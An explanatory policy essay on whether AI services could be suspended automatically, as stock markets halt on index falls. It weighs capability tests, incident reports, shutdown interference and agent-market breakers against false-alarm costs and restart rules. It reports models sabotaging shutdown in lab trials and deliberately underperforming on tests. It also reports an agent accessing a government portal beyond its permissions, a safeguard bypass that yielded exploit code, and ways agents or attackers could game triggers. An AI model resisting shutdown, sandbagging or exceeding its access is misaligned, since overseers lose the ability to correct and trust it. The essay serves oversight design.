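Under the AI Kill Switch Act, no service would have to stop until an official decided that an incident had occurred. A market-wide trading halt needs no such decision, because a 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggers it. AI services could stop automatically only if somebody found a measurement that worked as well for them as the index does for shares.

### What the index does well

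The S&P 500 is a single public number, so every exchange and trader can see whether a halt is due. The central price system receives a new value every second. No one party can easily move the index. A company that made up 7% of it would have to lose its entire value to trigger a halt alone. The index is also closely tied to the harm, since investors lose money when prices fall, and buyers tend to disappear during a steep fall.

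The index ran about four minutes late on 9 March 2020, and nine days later it triggered a halt in a market that was probably still working. But anyone could check both faults afterwards from trading records, and none of the four main candidates for an AI trigger does as well.

| Possible trigger | One public number? | How quickly available? | Hard for one party to move? | Tied to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
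| Failed capability tests | No agreed scale | Weeks or months | No, developers can train a model to pass | Shows what a model could do |
| Reported incidents | Possible, but reports are often secret | Days to months | No, companies classify their own incidents | Yes, after the event |
| Interference with a shutdown | A yes-or-no event that the operator sees | At once, if the operator logs it | No, a user could provoke it | A warning, often without harm |
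| Abnormal activity among agents | Only within one platform | Seconds | Depends on how many owners the agents have | Loosely |

### Failed capability tests

A failed test would start the coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed, but it is a poor trigger for suspending a service within minutes, because developers run such tests before a release or every few months. The model may also distort the result. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, cites experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

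The closest real case is the export order of 12 June 2026, after which Anthropic withdrew its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested at least eight other models, including two from OpenAI and one from Moonshot, and all of them could produce the same exploit.

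Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down. But if its comparison is right, stopping only one company's models made little sense, because either all the services should have stopped or none should have, depending on whether the ability was dangerous. A test result is a sensible trigger for a joint suspension only if testers run the same test on every leading model.

Anthropic also pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such a finding. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that scores a bypass on four measures: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily people can find it. A published score could one day trigger quick action on a single model. However, some of the companies drafting the scale are competitors, and each would gain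 if a rival's flaw scored high enough to suspend the rival's service.

### Incident reports that arrive too late

A count of harmful incidents is the trigger most directly tied to harm, but reports arrive slowly. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California already requires reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The kill switch bill before the U.S. Congress would also allow 15 days, starting when the company learns of the incident. It would exempt nonpublic information in those reports from public-records laws, so customers could not follow the count unless the government chose to publish it.

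Becoming aware of an incident can take much longer than reporting it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

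Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles a timeline from press reports and OpenAI's account. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing old training and testing records after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message on the 11th. They told the national cybersecurity agency on the 15th and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays within the government.

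A 15-day deadline would have brought the news forward to about the end of August, but it would not have shortened the first eight weeks, when nobody at OpenAI had noticed the incident. Suspending ChatGPT in June would not have helped either, because the agent was running on a research model, not the public service. A trigger for suspending services therefore has to distinguish incidents that a suspension could end from those it couldn't.

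A trigger based on the number of reported incidents would penalise careful monitoring, because the company that looks hardest for incidents will report the most. Share prices don't have this problem. Independent auditors could reduce it by searching every company's records in the same way, but such a search takes days or weeks.

### Interference with a shutdown

The bill already counts interference with a shutdown as an incident. An operator could detect some cases automatically, for example when an agent keeps using an account after the operator told it to stop.

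Researchers can easily get AI models to resist shutdown in the laboratory. Perez describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with more than 100,000 trials of 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a different benchmark using realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resistance was about 16%. Nobody knows the rate in ordinary use, so it is unclear how often a service would stop if a single case of resistance triggered a suspension.

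Even if AI agents very rarely resisted interruption, a rule that suspended services after any single case could take effect too often. Suppose users of all services interrupt agents ten million times a day, and one interruption in a million meets resistance. The rule would then trigger about ten suspensions a day. Most of the cases might be trivial, such as an agent that sent one last email because the instruction to stop reached it late.

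People could also cause such incidents on purpose. A user who wanted to stop every service could tell an agent to ignore stop instructions, then tell it to stop. Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent deleted its files and shut itself down because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. Any automatic breaker would need to verify who sent a stop instruction before acting on the instruction or on an agent's refusal to obey it.

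Interference is a better trigger for stopping one agent than for a wider suspension. An operator can cut off that agent from outside, by revoking its passwords or closing its connection, and then check whether other copies of the model behave the same way. The case for a wider suspension would become strong only if they did.

### Breakers for markets of AI agents

Agents that trade and negotiate with one another leave records that a computer can count every second, so their activity is the closest equivalent to a stock index. Researchers at Google DeepMind have set out the idea in two papers. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to step in and safeguards have to be in place beforehand. They treat the flash crash of May 2010 as a warning of how fast programs can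 trigger one another.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for agent markets that are partly sealed off from the open internet and the financial system. Possible triggers include a jump in transactions between agents, a group of agents taking an unusual share of computing resources, and a surge in the number of tools that agents create. The first response would be a mild one, such as higher fees or a cap on requests from the busiest agents. The last would pause all non-essential agent activity. The paper does not specify how large a jump or surge would trigger each step.

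It does argue that the triggers should be hidden and should change over time. Otherwise, capable agents would learn to stay just below them, for instance by spacing out transactions. Secrecy would also weaken the magnet effect, since nobody could rush to act before a threshold they couldn't see. But exchanges accept a common halt partly because each can check that the same rule applies to all. If a secret trigger stopped every AI service, the companies would have to trust whoever set it. An independent body could keep the current thresholds secret and publish them after each use, so the companies could at least check how it had applied them.

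An automatic suspension also requires someone who can see all the activity. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. A circuit breaker would be easy to set up in the first kind and would take some negotiation in the second. On the open internet, no one can see everything agents are doing, and no one could stop them all.

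*AgentCity* (2026) describes a smaller system in which three automatic freezes within 20 minutes trigger an emergency stop. Its designers recognise that an attacker could force a stop without breaking any rule by causing harmless-looking anomalies at the right intervals. They suggest a higher threshold for agents with good records, and human reviewers who can remove false alarms from the count, but they had not yet tested these measures. If a trigger covered the whole industry, the same attack could shut down every leading service.

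*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a breaker that follows the connections between agents. In a simulation of 17 agents, one failed, and the breaker blocked the six that depended on it directly or indirectly. The other ten kept working. Stopping only the affected agents limits the damage from a false alarm, but it requires a complete map of which agents depend on which. A single company might have such a map for its own agents.

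### A breaker tested in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested a circuit breaker on agents that trade shares. They first gave three language models 108 market situations, three times each, and asked what to do with a holding of 300 shares. Half the situations included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. Two of the models sold every time they saw the report, and the third sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

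The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one share, with hundreds of agents that bought and sold as often as the models had. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. The false report alone lowered the price by 0.1%. With 400 agents trading, it lowered the price by nearly 10%, because they all sold within the same four minutes.

Their breaker froze new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell in one minute by more than three times its usual variation. It used a fixed rule and did not wait for any language model to respond. In the runs with 400 agents, it cut the average fall from about 9.6% to 1.1%.

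A version of the American single-stock pause did much worse, never starting in 300 runs with the false report. The agents' sales took place over four minutes, slowly enough for the pause's price band to move down with them. A trigger that regulators had designed for one kind of crash therefore missed another, although both showed up in the same market price.

The simulation also supports stopping losing agents from trading rather than forcing them to sell. When Wang and Saxena replaced the first rule with one that made agents sell after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks led to the price falling by more than half. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their loss limit and so led to more sales, much as portfolio insurance had in 1987.

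The breaker often gave false alarms. In a calm hour it halted agents based on one model 0.6 times on average, and those based on another 2.4 times. Over a trading day of six and a half hours, that is about four halts for the first group and 16 for the second. Setting the trigger at five times the usual variation cut the hourly figures to 0.2 and 1.5. A broker might accept several ten-minute freezes a day for its automated customers, but the users of every leading AI service would not accept the same interruptions.

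The crash depended partly on the agents sharing the same interval between decisions. When each agent had its own interval, from one to ten minutes, only 13% of runs with 400 agents crashed. More importantly, the breaker could monitor a price. Agents that write software or answer customers have no common price, and a sudden rise in their activity may only mean that a popular product has launched.

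### Cutting the power once a week

*Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) describes a much blunter design that requires no measurement. Mechanical breakers, unconnected to the internet, would be fitted to the power supplies of all data centres, internet and mobile providers, and other large network sites. Each breaker would cut the power once a week, at the same moment worldwide, unless the site's human operator had acted within the previous three hours. This is one individual's proposal, published in his newsletter with an invitation to others to develop it.

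The breaker would trip if its operators did nothing, whether they had chosen to let the power fail, had forgotten, or could not reach the switch. Older safety systems also treat a missing signal as a sign of danger. Perez quotes an 1898 railway rule book that required a driver who heard a warning explosive on the track, and then saw no further signal, to assume the line ahead was unsafe.

The idea is attractive because no AI system could use persuasion to stop a mechanical switch from working. But a system might persuade the operators to keep the power on, or they might keep it on because the system had done nothing to alarm them. Rosenfeld concedes that people might not foresee an emergency. Trouble that began just after the weekly deadline could also continue for almost a week.

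False alarms would be common. If the scheme covered 10,000 sites and each operator had a one in 1,000 chance of missing the deadline each week, about ten sites would lose power every week. These would include telephone and internet networks that people need in an emergency. The scheme would also leave the competitive penalty in place, because each operator decides separately. A data centre whose operator let the power go off out of caution could lose customers to one whose operator did not.

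### How many halts would be mistakes?

Even an accurate trigger produces mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose a joint suspension is needed once in five years, and an automatic check catches 99% of such cases. If the check runs once a day, it runs about 1,825 times in those five years.

| Days with a false alarm | False halts in five years | False halts for each real one | Chance that a given halt is real |
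|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 35% |
| 1% | 18 | 18 | 5% |

If a check is right on 99% of days, about 18 of every 19 suspensions it causes would still be mistakes. The assumed 99% catch rate is also optimistic. Perez cites a monitor that caught about 95% of an agent's rule violations, and those were common enough for researchers to study.

As with coordinated pausing, a joint rule would make each company halt for the others' false alarms as well as its own. If five companies' checks each gave false alarms on 0.1% of days, all five would halt by mistake about nine times in five years. Requiring two alarms on the same day would cut that to about once in 270 years if the errors were independent, but one unusual news event or faulty software update could set off several checks at once. The stricter rule would also fail to trigger a halt when only one company could detect a danger.

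Nobody could confirm these rates quickly. The companies could run a trigger silently, recording when it would have stopped their services without stopping them. But even if it gave no alarm in 1,000 days, or nearly three years, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 0.3% of days, at 95% confidence. If real cases come once in five years, it would take decades to learn whether the trigger catches them.

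A mistaken trading halt does little harm because it takes up only 15 minutes of a 390-minute trading day and orders wait in the queue. An AI suspension could last for days and interrupt hospitals, offices and agents mid-task. If a needless one-day suspension cost the economy $1 billion (an invented figure), a trigger with false alarms on 1% of days would waste about $18 billion for each real emergency it caught. If the cost were proportional to the suspension's length, 15-minute suspensions would waste less than $200 million per real emergency.

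The harm from a suspension would probably not be so proportional, because stopping itself does damage. Perez recounts a railway disaster in Quebec in July 2013, when firefighters dealing with a blaze on a parked oil train shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying the air brakes. The train later rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and 47 people died. An agent that controls a pump or a warehouse may likewise need to put its equipment into a safe state before it stops. Frequent false alarms are tolerable only where the stops they trigger are short and safe.

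### Showing that the fault is gone

A stock market reopens when buyers and sellers settle on a price, but before an AI service returns, someone has to conclude that the fault is gone or never existed.

Fable 5 is a real example. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the finding with the government and Amazon and training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and that government researchers tested it. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

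The new classifier used for the repair also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and nobody had published a standard in advance for what would be good enough. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce. A joint suspension would need firmer terms, because several companies would be waiting and each would want to return first.

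Aviation has a clearer procedure. US regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents, and the 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. Neither order set a date for return to service. Perez explains that airlines could fly the 787 again once they had modified its battery system by an approved method. The 737 MAX needed new software, new training and a directive listing the repairs each aircraft required. The regulators did not require the accident investigations to finish first, so the airlines had to show that they had removed the risk, but not that anyone fully understood its cause.

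This is a sensible model for AI, where nobody may fully explain why a model misbehaved. But an engineer can inspect a battery on each aircraft, whereas a tester can try only some of the requests users might send. A fix that blocks one technique may leave a similar one open. AI law gives little guidance on this. Of the 40 AI governance documents Perez examined, seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully specifies when it may run again.

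A restart rule should treat a false alarm differently from a confirmed fault. A short joint stop that ends automatically suits a false alarm, because no company has to prove that its service is safe. Tomašev and colleagues also want procedures for resuming work safely after an unwarranted interruption, which matters for agents stopped halfway through a task. After a confirmed fault, services that passed a published test could return in stages, as the Anthropic models did, starting with a limited group of customers.

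### Automatic rules and human judgement

People do not reliably stop things when they should. In about 80% of the 1,213 AI incidents that Perez analysed, nobody stopped the system, although in some of them nobody could have. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when their approach becomes unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time. Someone monitoring for an alarm that almost never sounds stops paying attention and tends to accept what the machine reports. An AI executive would also know what a suspension would cost the company.

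An automatic rule avoids these weaknesses and treats every company alike, but it can be attacked. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. A system that could stop every leading AI service would attract criminals and hostile governments, and they would not need to hack it if they could feed it false data.

Automatic triggers therefore make most sense for small stops. A company can freeze an agent that ignores an instruction, or slow a group of agents whose activity suddenly jumps, and a mistake will delay work by a few minutes. No available measurement is good enough to justify suspending all the leading services without a human decision.

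An alarm could still force that decision to happen quickly. The exchanges opened their conference call before each halt of March 2020, and AI companies could open one when two of them detected the same danger. They might immediately disable the one function involved, such as running code, for an hour. The function would then resume unless a named official extended or widened the stop. This default could end a stop too early in a real emergency. But false alarms are likely to outnumber real ones, so the opposite default would keep services off by mistake far more often.
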